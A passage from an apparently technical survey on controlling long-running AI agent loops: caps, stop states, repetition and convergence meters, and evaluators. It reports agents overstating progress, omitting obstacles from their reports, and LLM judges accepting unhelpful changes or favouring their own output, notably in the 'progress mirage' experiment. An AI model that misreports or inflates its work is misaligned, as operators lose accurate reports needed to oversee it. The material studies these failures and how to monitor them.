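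Many of these paths do not look like loops in the source code. A developer may register a tool in one file while a framework, the ready-made library on which the agent runs, calls it from another. IAL-Scan therefore reconstructs the paths without running the program:

1. It reads the Python files and records the loops, model calls, tool calls, changes to stored state, exits and limits.
2. It adds connections that the framework creates, using built-in descriptions of eight common frameworks.
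3. It draws all of this as a graph and finds the groups of steps in which every step can lead back to every other.
4. It keeps the groups that an agent can actually reach and that contain costly or state-growing actions.
5. For each group, it works out what decides whether the loop continues, and whether a limit covers the whole path.

The last step requires finding a limit that applies to the loop itself, not just one nearby. If an outer loop uses an evaluator to decide whether to rerun an agent, a cap on the agent's own turns does not stop the outer loop from rerunning it forever. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count as a limit either.

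The main example comes from a project called bisheng. One of its functions calls a model repeatedly as long as the model's reply ends with a request to use a tool. If the request is for a web search, the function adds the reply and a tool message to the history, then sends the longer history back to the model. The code's "break" statement exits only the inner loop over the tool requests in one reply. The outer loop ends when a reply no longer ends with a tool request. That may well happen in ordinary use, but the function has no limit on calls or time to guarantee that it stops.

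The researchers scanned 6,549 repositories of agent applications. The graph analysis produced 340 candidates, and a language model that could only dismiss candidates reduced them to 74 reports. Two of the researchers reviewed each report and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, so 91.9% of the reports were correct. The most common patterns were retries without a cap (17 cases), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no limit on turns (14). In the six false alarms, a limit did exist, but in a place the tool had not connected to the loop, such as a framework's default setting.

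These 68 failures are in the code's structure. The reviewers confirmed that nothing bounded the path, but this does not mean that each loop had run away in practice.

Precision also doesn't measure missed cases. The researchers reviewed alerts from two other language-model methods and found seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed. They searched only the 264 projects in which the graph analysis had already found a candidate, so nobody knows how many failures remain in the other 6,285. The filtering step also gave different results on the same code, keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures over three runs.

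Hou and colleagues deliberately excluded stalls that have no cause visible in the code. If the overnight agent spent 460 of the 500 cycles its cap allows rewriting the same date parser, IAL-Scan would correctly report nothing.

### Stopping in good order

When the cap ends a run, the harness should record why. Macedo distinguishes five end states: success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled and exhausted. An error or a spent budget never counts as success. Macedo classified 50 published loop designs by hand and found that 74% named their end states.

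Software can easily fail to record this distinction. Joshi describes harnesses that store an error as "completed". Joshi also found that their own harness could show a reply as complete after the connection had closed early. An engineer who sees "completed" in the morning may deploy a repository with seven failing tests.

The agent's own report should not determine a run's final status either. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) count a run as finished only when an outer control loop records its final status. That loop can reopen the run if the agent writes its report too early. Work done after a reopening should count toward the original cap, because a new allowance would reset the counter.

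Some harnesses warn the model before it reaches the limit. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes a system that reports usage after every tenth of the budget and tells the model to finish at nine tenths. *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026) measured the effect of warnings on 217 questions chosen because they tend to cause endless loops. Warnings after 65% of the budget reduced average use from 47,500 to 42,000 tokens. The harness also forced an answer at the limit, so every run produced one, but even at the best setting only 43.8% of the answers were correct. A forced answer may be worth keeping, but it should be labeled "exhausted".

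The model might ignore a warning, so the harness needs to reserve time for an orderly stop. Bhardwaj and colleagues divide a total time limit W into W − r for work and r for a written handoff. In an eight-hour run with a 15-minute reserve, work stops after 7 hours and 45 minutes, so the whole run, including the handoff, still fits within eight hours. They allow no reserve when a person triggers the emergency stop, because that person wants everything to end at once.

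Without a handoff, a task that needs more than one budget may never finish, however often the operator restarts it. For the overnight agent, a useful handoff contains the current files, the list of failing tests and the fixes that did not work. Macedo recommends keeping this record on disk, outside the conversation.

Some actions are dangerous to interrupt. If the agent is halfway through changing the format of a customer table when the deadline arrives, killing the command could leave half the records unreadable. The harness should start such an action only if its maximum duration fits into the time left. The agent should also use database transactions where they are available, because they apply either all of a change or none of it. If the harness lets an action of length A finish after the deadline, the run's actual time limit is W + A.

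A crash can still interrupt a run at any point, so Joshi's harness logs each command with side effects before starting it, and logs the result before showing it. After a crash, the harness labels any command without a logged result "outcome unknown, check before repeating". Without the log entry, a restarted agent might send the same 400 emails again.

### Choosing the cap

Past runs are the best guide to how large a cap should be. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) set a limit of 2,500 tokens after preliminary tests without one. In those tests, successful attempts almost always ended well before that length, while attempts that ran longer were stuck in repetitive reasoning. The researchers did not try other limits, so the figure is plausible but not tuned.

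Suppose the software team has records of 200 similar runs, all with a generous cap of 500 cycles. In these invented figures, 160 runs succeeded and 40 did not. The table shows how many more runs would have succeeded with each increase in the cap, and what the increase would have cost at 10 cents per cycle. It assumes that late successes came, on average, halfway through each interval.

| Increase in the cap | Extra successes | Extra cycles used by all runs | Cost per extra success |
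|---|---|---|---|
| From 150 to 300 | 8 | 6,900 | $86 |
| From 300 to 500 | 2 | 8,200 | $410 |

A cap of 150 is enough for the other 150 successes. Whether to raise it depends on what a finished repository is worth. If an engineer would need two hours to finish one by hand, $86 may be a fair price, but $410 probably isn't.

Most of the extra cycles come from the 40 runs that never succeed, since each uses every cycle it is allowed. The video study found a similar pattern. On its loop-prone questions, accuracy was 43.8% with the limit at 125 and 42.9% at 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Average token use rose by 19% from the lowest of the four limits tested to the highest.

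A cap that is too low stops runs that were about to succeed and wastes the resources they used. Bhardwaj and colleagues discovered this when they began enforcing their time limits. Of their 69 loops, 65 allowed 60 seconds for ten attempts, but a real agent took a median of 48.3 seconds for one attempt. Nobody had noticed the problem because the demonstration script needed only 0.4 seconds.

They replaced the limits with 90 seconds per allowed attempt plus the reserve. They based the 90 seconds on the 75th percentile of 31 measured attempts, which was 72.5 seconds. They did not use the maximum because it rose from 177.6 to 270.6 seconds between two rounds of measurement, while the 75th percentile stayed the same. The limit applies to the whole run, so a slow attempt can use time left over from faster ones. A 72.5-second timeout on each attempt would have cut off about a quarter of them.

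When there are few records, a cap set at the length of the longest past success may well cut off a run that would have succeeded. If the next success is comparable to the n past ones, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among them by length, so it is longer than all of them with probability 1/(n + 1). With 19 past successes, the cap would still cut off the next one 5% of the time. This estimate requires similar tasks, and a new model or a larger repository can make the old lengths irrelevant.

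Old caps also distort the records. If every earlier run stopped at 150 cycles, the data contain no successes at 200, even if some runs would have succeeded by then. The team should occasionally let a few runs continue past the usual cap, under a spending limit, to find out whether longer runs succeed.

Even with a well-chosen cap, each hopeless run continues until it reaches the cap. In the example above, the 40 failures would use 6,000 cycles under a cap of 150. To avoid most of those cycles, the harness would have to detect hopeless runs at cycle 30.

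## Meters that detect repetition and settling

Some hopeless runs are easy to recognise because the agent keeps making the same request and getting the same reply. In other runs, the agent rewrites a file repeatedly until the changes shrink to a few characters. Software can detect both patterns from the log without knowing anything about the task. It reports them as a progress meter, a number that the harness computes during the run and the operator reads as the distance left to the goal. These meters measure how much the run is still changing, so when it stops, they give the same reading whether it is finished or stuck.

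### Repeated calls

Since the overnight agent's full state never recurs, a repetition meter has to compare only part of each step. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, compare the tool call and the reply. They define the signature of step t as

xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ)

Here aₜ is the call, oₜ is the reply, and κ removes differences in spacing and argument order. Step t is a repeat if its signature equals any earlier step's. The same call with a new reply does not count as a repeat, since the agent has learned something from the reply.

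In one run, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It asked for the next unvisited server and received the coordinates 3,0. It repeated the call twice and got 3,0 both times, because it had not yet marked that server as visited.

The researchers measured how often this happens with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 300 tasks from CodeGym, a collection of programming problems that an agent solves through tool calls. When the model could see its full history, 29.0% of runs contained at least one repeat. Long runs often exceed the context window, so many harnesses replace older messages with a summary. When summarization started at 4,096 tokens, the share of runs with a repeat rose to 57.3%.

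Lost records explain much of this increase. The researchers sampled the agent's next action from 300 histories, with and without the record of its latest call. The agent repeated that call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% without it. But keeping records does not prevent every repeat. Under summarisation, a quarter of the runs repeated a call that was still verbatim in the context, and adding a ledger of past actions to the summary left the share of runs with a repeat at 62.7%.

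### What a repeat predicts

Runs that contain a repeat fail more often. With summarised history, Qwen3-8B failed in 85% of runs with a repeat and 68% of runs without one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, the rates were 48% and 12%. Repetition may not be the cause, because hard tasks tend to produce longer runs, which leave more room for both repeats and failure.

A single repeat is also a poor reason to stop. Gemini's percentages correspond to 103 runs with a repeat, of which 49 failed, and 197 without one, of which 23 failed. A harness that stopped every run at its first repeat would have cut short 54 runs that went on to succeed and 49 that went on to fail.

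Chen and colleagues tested several ways of acting on repetition, all with Qwen3-8B and summarised history.

| Intervention | Runs with a repeated call | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.00 |
| Refuse repeated calls | 5.7% | 25.3% | 14.71 |
| End the run when a detector finds it stuck | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.08 |
| Train the model against repeats | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.67 |
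| The same training with a higher learning rate | 0.7% | 19.3% | 1.60 |

Blocking repeated calls barely helped. The software returned the earlier reply with a warning, so few repeats ran, but the agent still proposed a repeat in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. Ending stuck runs may have lost some successes, but the difference of 3.4 percentage points is only about ten tasks and could be chance.

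The researchers collected repeated calls from the agent's own runs, paired each with the first later call that broke the loop, and trained the model to prefer the later call in the same situation. The share of runs with a repeat fell to 6.1%, and the model solved about as many tasks as before in two-thirds fewer steps. Two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, solved about 7 percentage points more tasks after the same kind of training.

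The last row of the table shows a way to lower the reading without making the agent any better. An agent that gives up after one or two steps has little opportunity to repeat itself. Chen and colleagues express this as an inequality. Suppose that, once the harness has begun summarising, every working action has a probability of at least δ of being a repeat. If the agent averages at most ε repeats per task, then

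average number of working actions ≤ ε / δ

With δ = 0.25 and ε = 0.5, the agent can average at most two such actions. To repeat itself less without doing less, it has to get better at telling old actions from new ones, which lowers δ.

The main training run seems to have achieved some of this. At steps 5 to 9, repeats fell from 22.3% to 4.1% of actions, so shorter runs do not explain the whole improvement. On the 164 tasks that the trained agent answered within four steps on average, both agents succeeded 30.1% of the time, but the trained agent took 2.7 steps and the untrained agent took 13.0.

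### Repetition as a call for help

Repetition was a much stronger warning in a study of Jev, a fast model that picks an action from a list without writing out any reasoning. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, tested it in three text games. They counted how often it took the same action in the same observed state, which includes its location and inventory. In the navigation game, Jev solved all 36 tasks in which it never took an action three times in the same state, and only 3 of the 64 in which it did.

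The repetition count alone would have favored the less successful of two methods for preventing repeats in the navigation game. The first method replaced each repeat with Jev's next-best action, which cut excess repeats from 5,462 to 42 and raised success from 39% to 62%. The second, the researchers' own, gave control to a language model for two actions whenever Jev was about to repeat itself a third time. With a DeepSeek model as the helper, this method left 282 excess repeats, but success reached 97%.

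The meter did help time the intervention. In another comparison, a language model took over either after repetition or at random moments, for about the same total number of actions. The success rate in the navigation game was 99% with the repetition trigger and 74% with random timing. Some of this difference may come from the length of the takeovers, because triggered takeovers lasted up to two actions and random ones lasted only one.

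These results suggest that when the overnight agent repeats itself a few times, it is better to change something than to stop the run immediately. The harness could pass the problem to a stronger model or restart from a clean summary, and stop the run only if the repetition continues.

A meter that detects repetition gives no warning of a single fatal mistake. In the cooking game, Jev with GPT-6 Astra as its helper failed 17 of 100 games. All 17 ended after Jev did something irreversible, and none ran out of steps.

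### Measuring the change between drafts

A model seldom writes exactly the same long text twice, so a meter for drafts has to measure how much each one differs from the previous one. There are two common ways to do this.

The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives a normalized distance between 0 and 1. For example, "the test fails" becomes "the tests fail" with one insertion and one deletion. Both have 14 characters, so the normalized distance is 2/14, or about 0.14. Edit distance does not measure meaning. Changing "now safe" to "not safe" in a text of 1,500 characters takes one substitution, a normalized distance of about 0.0007.

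Embedding distance is an attempt to measure meaning. A separate model converts each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If eₜ is the embedding of draft t, then

dₜ = 1 − cos(angle between eₜ and eₜ₋₁)

The value is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite.

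Either meter needs a threshold ε and a patience window k. The harness stops the loop once the distance has stayed below ε for k rounds in a row. Suppose chance alone pushes one distance in five below the threshold. With k = 2, a false stop requires two of these in a row, which has a 1 in 25 chance for any given pair of rounds if the rounds are independent. Real drafts build on each other, so a longer window probably helps less than this.

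### Drafts that settle and drafts that wander

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each. They counted a text as settled once two revisions in a row had an edit distance below 0.02 and changed the word count by less than 3%. All 50 texts settled, after an average of 2.4 revisions at the default temperature. The average distance Δₜ between version t and version t + 1 closely followed the curve

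Δₜ ≈ 0.0585 e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

This gives 0.066 for the first revision, 0.030 for the second, 0.016 for the third and 0.008 for the sixth. The part above 0.0070 shrinks by 60% with each revision, but the 0.0070 remains, which is about ten characters per revision in an abstract of 1,500 characters. A process that followed this curve forever would never settle on a single text, because its changes would never shrink to zero. A meter with a threshold ε well below 0.007 might therefore never stop the loop.

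A draft can also start changing again after a revision leaves it unchanged. At the default temperature, 47 of the 50 texts went through at least one revision unchanged, but only 28 went through the tenth unchanged. The other 19 changed again after an earlier revision had left them unchanged. At temperature 0, all 50 went through at least one revision unchanged, and 46 went through the tenth unchanged.

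The prompt probably contributed to this result, because its instructions were to leave a sentence alone if it was already optimal and to avoid unnecessary paraphrasing. Settling seemed to go along with better writing. An AI judge preferred the final version to the original in all ten cases it examined, but ten is a small sample.

With other instructions, a loop may not settle at all. Tacheny started two loops from the same sentence about music connecting people and ran each for 50 rounds with the same 8-billion-parameter model. One prompt asked for a slightly more fluent version that kept the meaning. The similarity between successive sentences stayed between 0.82 and 0.95, where 1 means the same. The other prompt asked the model to summarise the sentence and then negate its main idea. The similarity then mostly fluctuated between 0.2 and 0.6, and Tacheny's software found no stable group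 of sentences. The prompt can therefore make this difference, but a test with one starting sentence can't establish how often it does.

Whether the first loop settled depends on the meter. The sentence's meaning stayed roughly constant, but the model was still rewording it in round 50. A harness using Wu and colleagues' edit-distance threshold would have let the loop continue, while one using a suitable embedding threshold would have stopped it.

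### A test of early stopping

Shrivastava tested such a rule directly on the drafting loop described earlier, in which a writer answers a question and a critic responds. He stopped the loop when the embedding distance had stayed below 0.06 for two rounds. One question asked whether cypress and ajuga are both genera, and the correct answer was no.

| Round | Words in the draft | Distance from the previous draft | Quality score |
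|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | – | 0.54 |
| 2 | 82 | 0.144 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 110 | 0.027 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 162 | 0.007 | 0.62 |

The distance first fell below 0.06 in round 3 and stayed below it in round 4, so the loop stopped after round 4 instead of the usual six rounds. Between those two rounds, the draft grew by almost half, which an edit-distance meter would have recorded as a large change, but the draft's embedding hardly moved.

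Shrivastava then compared several stopping rules on the same drafts for 60 questions.

| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Change in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Always after round 3 | 3.00 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Always after round 1 | 1.00 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Distance, critic and AI judge combined | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
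| Best-scoring round, chosen in hindsight | 2.73 | +170% | +0.115 |

The distance rule saved 38% of the tokens at similar quality, but always stopping after three rounds saved more. Returning the first draft used the fewest tokens and had the highest average score of any rule that could work in practice, though its advantage over running six rounds was small enough to be due to chance. These questions have short answers, which leaves little for later drafts to improve. A fairer test of the distance rule would use tasks that vary in how many rounds they need.

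The threshold also barely distinguished one run from another. About 80% of the distances were below 0.06, so the rule tended to stop the loop soon after round 3, the earliest round it could. Patience is meant to absorb occasional rises and dips in the distance, but it cannot find the best draft. The hindsight rule needed a quality score for every round, which the distances don't provide.

The other available signals did no better. Waiting for the critic's approval never ended a run early. The combined rule used fewer rounds, but it required a score from an AI judge in each one, which made it more expensive than running all six.

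### What a contraction proof would need

The convergence claim that Shrivastava withdrew was that the drafting loop is a contraction. A function F is a contraction if there is some number q below 1 such that, for every pair of states x and y,

distance(F(x), F(y)) ≤ q × distance(x, y)

Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that, in a space without gaps, such a function has exactly one fixed point, a state that F leaves unchanged. Applying F repeatedly leads toward that point from any starting point. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that after k steps, the remaining distance is at most qᵏ times the initial distance.

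The job described earlier, which deletes half of its temporary files and then writes 2 GB of new ones, is a contraction. Each cycle halves the difference between any two starting amounts, so q = ½, and the fixed point is 4 GB. Starting from 5 GB, the amount falls to 4.5, 4.25, 4.125 and so on.

For a contraction, the size of the last step limits how far there is left to go:

distance left ≤ q / (1 − q) × size of the last step

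In the disk example the factor is 1, so after a step of 0.25 GB at most 0.25 GB remains. With q = 0.99 the factor is 99, so the remaining distance can be up to 99 times the last step. Without a known value of q below 1, a small step puts no limit on the remaining distance, so a distance of 0.007 between two drafts does not show that the loop is close to a final answer.

To prove that a drafting loop is a contraction, someone would have to remove the randomness, so that the same draft always led to the same next draft. They would also have to find a single q for every pair of possible drafts, including those that no run has produced. The distance would have to be zero only for identical drafts, which embeddings do not guarantee. Shrivastava withdrew the claim because nobody has proved such a bound for a language model, and because repeated calls to a model service can return different text.

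Logs can more easily count against the claim that a loop is a contraction than support it. In a contraction, every step is smaller than the one before until the process stops, but about 95% of Shrivastava's runs broke this pattern. Randomness could explain some of these deviations, but then the theorem in this form would not apply.

A contraction may not even be desirable. If paraphrasing were a contraction over all sentences, repeated paraphrasing would eventually turn every sentence into the same one, regardless of its original meaning. A useful result would have to be limited to texts that share a meaning.

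Such proofs are possible for some loops inside a neural network. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) studies a network that passes its internal state, a list of numbers, through the same layers many times. Suppose the layers multiply the distance between two states by at most λ, and the old state enters them with weight α. One pass then multiplies that distance by at most αλ, so the process converges if αλ is below 1. If λ = 3 and α = 0.3, then αλ = 0.9. A loop that passes text between a writer and a critic has no comparable weight to adjust.

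### Slow cycles

A meter that compares each draft only with the previous one does not detect a cycle. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to paraphrase texts 15 times in a row. The paraphrases tended to alternate, each resembling the one two rounds earlier. GPT-4o mini, for example, switched between calling the filibuster a "safeguard" that works "in this way" and a "protection" that works "in this manner".

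The researchers measured the pattern by averaging the edit distance between each text and the text two rounds back, then subtracting the average from 1. Perfect alternation gives a value of 1, but a text that never changes does too, so the distance between neighbouring drafts also needs checking. GPT-4o mini scored 0.83 on English sentences. The pattern persisted when the researchers switched between prompts or between models, and also appeared when a model repeatedly polished a text. Wu and colleagues' abstracts settled instead, perhaps because their model was newer or its prompt discouraged needless changes.

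The sentences from Tacheny's negation loop also seem to contain a cycle. From round 20 onwards, reality is described as fluid, subjective or chaotic in the even-numbered sentences and as fixed or ordered in the odd-numbered ones. Tacheny classified the loop as wandering and reported no oscillation.

To catch cycles, the harness can compare each draft with the last ten and record the smallest distance. It can compare actions in the same way. If the overnight agent keeps repeating the same six calls, a meter that stores only the last five will never find a match. Yu and colleagues' counter covers much more of the run. In a household game, the counter interrupted Jev when Jev kept examining, opening and closing a microwave with a tomato inside. The language model took the tomato out, and Jev finished the task six steps later.

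### Rewording that hides repetition

Exact comparison misses repetition if even a trivial detail changes. After five identical calls in a row, the harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reminds the agent that it may be stuck, but any change in the arguments restarts the count. An agent that runs the same failing test with a different display option each time would never get the reminder. Comparing replies has the same problem. Many test reports end with the running time, so two identical failures look different if one took 3.41 seconds and the other 3.38. The harness should remove times and similar details before comparing.

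Other rules are based on similarity. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests flagging consecutive actions whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.95. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) compares the words in consecutive reasoning steps and flags an overlap above 75%. When an agent submits three answers in a row without doing any work in between, the evaluation software in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a language model to check whether the answers all mean the same thing, and ends the run if they do.

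Looser rules also flag more useful work. Chen and colleagues counted near-duplicates, such as calls to the same tool with slightly different arguments. With full history, near-duplicates appeared in 76% of tasks and were more common in tasks the agent solved. Agents often find bugs by trying small variations, so near-duplicates are better treated as a reason to check other evidence than as a reason to stop.

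### Legitimate waiting

Sometimes an agent should repeat itself. If the overnight agent starts a 20-minute build and checks on it once a minute, it may receive "still running" 19 times. By Chen and colleagues' definition, 18 of those checks are repeats. Their tasks came from self-contained programming problems, where asking again without doing anything else is usually pointless, but on a live server the reply can change while the agent does nothing.

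Training against repetition can also discourage reasonable checks. When an earlier call had already returned different replies, so that trying it again made sense, the untrained model did so 52% of the time and the trained model 36%.

*CANDID* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer through its screen, uses a second check to reduce false alarms. The first check flags a proposal to wait or scroll if at least two of the last few actions were of the same type. The system then asks the model whether the proposed action would continue a loop without progress, but leaves out the first check's result so that it doesn't influence the answer.

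For builds and similar jobs, the engineer can avoid the problem by giving the agent a command that returns only when the job ends or a time limit expires. The whole wait then takes one cycle, so the meter has nothing to flag.

### Settling on a wrong answer

Neither kind of meter can detect that an answer is wrong once the agent has stopped revising it. When the overnight agent settles on its faulty date fix, its edits shrink to nothing, just as they would after a correct fix. A better threshold or a longer patience window would not help, because the logs from the two cases can contain exactly the same distances.

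Runs can fail without repeating a call far more often than they repeat one. After Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, 74.1% of its runs failed but only 6.1% contained a repeated call, so at least 68% of all runs failed without one.

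## Testing whether the meter tracks the real goal

A meter has to measure achievement to catch a wrong answer that has stopped changing. The engineer with the overnight agent could use the agent's own estimate that it is 80% done, a second model's opinion of the repository, or the number of failing tests. Any of these can improve while the repository gets no better. Before relying on one, the engineer needs to compare it with something closer to the real goal and find out how often the meter is wrong.

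### What each meter observes

The table runs roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Meter | What it observes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | What the agent remembers and chooses to mention | Steps it skipped or wrongly believes it completed |
| An LLM judge | The files, the changes and the message history | Effects that the text does not show |
| A trained model of remaining distance or step value | The same text, compared with past runs | Problems that past runs did not have |
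| Visible tests | How the code behaves on known cases | How it behaves on other cases |
| An outside measurement | A database, a count of customers, hidden tests | Anything the measurement leaves out |

Reports, judges and trained models are usually in-band evaluators, which use only what the agent wrote or produced. An out-of-band evaluator measures the outside world independently. Visible tests fall in between because they run the code, but the agent can read them and perhaps edit them.

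*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent that had to create a note on a phone with a given name and text. The LLM judges saw both on the screen and reported success, but the agent had never saved the note. A list of the files on the phone would have shown that the note was missing.

An agent's report can also mislead by omission. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, these models omitted obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than an earlier model. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced the omissions.

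Some agent reports can be checked against a software log. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), software records which files' contents reached the agent. A judge then compares this log with the agent's report to see whether the agent admitted any gaps. This is much easier for a judge than deciding whether the work is good.

A model acting as judge can also favour its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for employees on any task, yet models preferred their own output to better human work. A more capable judge may not help. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes Jinming Yang and colleagues' study of 20 models, in which greater capability did not reduce this bias and sometimes made it worse.

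### How a learned meter gets its labels

To train a meter, developers collect finished runs, label each state sₜ with a number yₜ, and train a model f to predict the label from the state. If training minimises the average of (f(sₜ) − yₜ)², the best possible f returns the average label of the training states that look like sₜ. The meaning of the meter's reading therefore depends on the label.

- Outcome: yₜ is 1 if the run eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. The reading is the share of past runs that succeeded from similar states.
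- Remaining distance: yₜ is the number of steps the run still needed. Only successful runs have this label, so the reading assumes success.
- Step value: the change in an outcome meter, f(sₜ₊₁) − f(sₜ), estimates how much one step raised or lowered the chance of success.
- Judged progress: yₜ is an estimate by a person or a model of how much of the task is complete.

Suppose 100 past runs reached a state where 38 of 40 tests passed, and 30 of those runs later succeeded, taking five more cycles on average. In that state, a meter trained on outcomes reads 0.3, despite the high pass rate. A meter trained on remaining distance reads five cycles, although the other 70 runs never finished. Both readings are accurate averages of their labels, but they depend on the agents in the training data, and a better agent might succeed 60% of the time from the same state.

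*Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents RePro, a method that uses judged progress, with labels that the agent writes in hindsight.

1. Before each action, the agent writes a live estimate p̃ₜ of how much of the task is complete.
2. After the run, the agent reads the whole record, including the outcome, and writes a revised estimate pₜ for every step.
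3. Training rewards the agent for success, for live estimates close to the revised ones, and for steps that raise the revised estimate. The last reward is β(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ), where β is a fixed weight.

Before this training, another model writes revised estimates for a set of successful runs, and the agent learns to imitate them.

A pilot study suggested that progress estimates had to be made in hindsight to be useful. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, asking for an estimate before each action lowered the success rate from 57.4% to 53.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 42.8% to 36.3% for GPT-5.1. In one case, the model reported 80% progress because it mistakenly counted a colour as already selected. Showing the models earlier runs with progress estimates added in hindsight raised success to 59.6% for DeepSeek and 47.3% for GPT-5.1. Some of this gain came from the example runs themselves, since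 the same runs with random estimates gave success rates of 57.8% and 45.3%.

Agents given the full training had WebShop success rates 6 to 12 percentage points higher than trained agents that wrote estimates without hindsight. This shows that the labels helped train a better agent, but not that the readings are accurate. Ma and colleagues say that progress on such tasks has no objective true value to check against.

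The RePro evaluation instead compared estimates in runs that eventually succeeded with estimates in runs that failed. Estimates in successful runs were higher by an average of 6 to 32 points with RePro and less than 2 points with the baseline. But the RePro figures use estimates the agent revised after learning the outcome, so a gap is expected. Someone deciding at cycle 30 whether to stop a run has only the live estimate, which this comparison did not test.

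### The progress mirage

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) calls a loop a "progress mirage" if it reports progress while real results stagnate or get worse. To study this, Park and Choi gave the same agent three different evaluators.

The agent's task was to edit a website's signup pages so that more visitors signed up. After each edit, a simulator calculated how many of a fixed group of artificial visitors would sign up. Its formula used four features: whether the landing page had a clear signup button, how large the page was, how many steps signing up took, and how long the text was. The simulator used the same random numbers throughout a run, so the count could change only if the pages did.

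The agent ran on a network with no route to the simulator. Before each run, the researchers confirmed that their own software could fetch a secret string from the simulator and that the agent could not. They also searched the agent's output for the string after every cycle and never found it.

In each cycle, the agent proposed a change and the evaluator accepted or rejected it. After a rejection, the software restored the last accepted version. These were the evaluators:

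- The self-report evaluator accepted any change if the agent had edited files and given a reason.
- The judge was a stronger model that read the complete files, the changes, the agent's summary and its own past verdicts. Its prompt told it to reject by default and warned that decorative additions could make pages too heavy.
- The out-of-band evaluator accepted a change only if simulated signups rose. It also told the agent the numbers.

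Each evaluator handled three runs of six cycles, starting from an average of 33.3 signups. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them signups stayed the same or fell.

| Result | Self-report | Judge | Out-of-band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted changes that did not help | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Share of unhelpful changes accepted | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Share of improvements accepted | 100% | 63% | 100% |
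| Average peak signups | 95.0 | 100.0 | 113.0 |
| Average final signups | 76.7 | 86.7 | 113.0 |

The out-of-band evaluator used the simulator's count to make its decisions, so its error rates are zero by construction and its runs always ended at their peak. The experiment measured how much worse the other two evaluators did.

One run with the self-report evaluator shows how the mirage develops. The agent removed two steps, which raised signups from 33 to 47. A clearer headline and button raised them to 95, and removing a verification step raised them to 104. Then it added customer praise, an email field and a testimonial, which lowered signups by 6, 1 and 6, to 91. The loop recorded all six changes as improvements.

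The judge wrongly accepted a styled banner with a list of benefits, which lost 23 signups. It wrongly rejected rewrites that gained 15 and 16 signups, suspecting that they had broken some links. It also rejected removing email verification, which gained 7 signups, because this would let in unverified users. A real business might well agree with the judge on this last change, since the simulator counted every signup equally.

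On a second task, the success criteria were visible in the work. The pages needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The same judge made no errors, while half of the changes the self-report evaluator accepted still brought no improvement. The judge therefore seems to have had trouble with the first task because it lacked information. It could work out a page's size from the files, but not how much page size mattered to the simulated visitors.

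The out-of-band evaluator also gave the agent information, which might have helped it propose better changes. To separate this effect from the effect of the evaluator's decisions, Park and Choi ran a sign-only variant that told the agent whether each change was accepted but not the signup numbers. Final signups averaged 110.0 (range 104 to 122) in the sign-only variant and 113.0 (range 92 to 130) in the full version. Most of the benefit probably came from the decisions, but with only three runs of each version, seeing the numbers could still have had a moderate effect.

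The idea for the experiment came from a real deployment, in which an agent loop ran a consumer web service for 61 cycles over about six weeks. The loop judged each cycle by whether it produced a new way of analysing the situation, and it accepted all 57 cycles that it evaluated. Meanwhile, visits, signups, payments and search indexing were zero or flat. The loop detected this stagnation but treated it as another piece of analysis. After the operators switched to an out-of-band evaluator that checked real results, the next cycles moved from writing analyses to releasing changes. Park and Choi say that a single case without a control group can't show what caused the shift.

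The paper also describes the experiment as a pilot, with one agent model and one open-ended task. The judge accepted 4 of 10 unhelpful changes (40%) and 5 of 8 improvements (63%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals run from 12% to 74% for unhelpful changes and from 24% to 92% for improvements. The data therefore do not rule out a judge that accepts good and bad changes equally often.

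Park and Choi also changed the definition of a mirage during the study. Under their draft preregistration, which set out the hypotheses before the experiment, only accepted changes that left signups exactly the same counted as mirages. By that definition, every evaluator had a mirage rate of zero on the signup task, because all the unhelpful changes that the in-band evaluators accepted had reduced signups. They therefore counted reductions as well. This makes sense, since a reduction is worse than no change, but changing a definition during a study makes it easier to get the expected result. They disclosed the change and reported results under both definitions. They also disclosed that they had not frozen the preregistration as planned and had modified the apparatus along the way.

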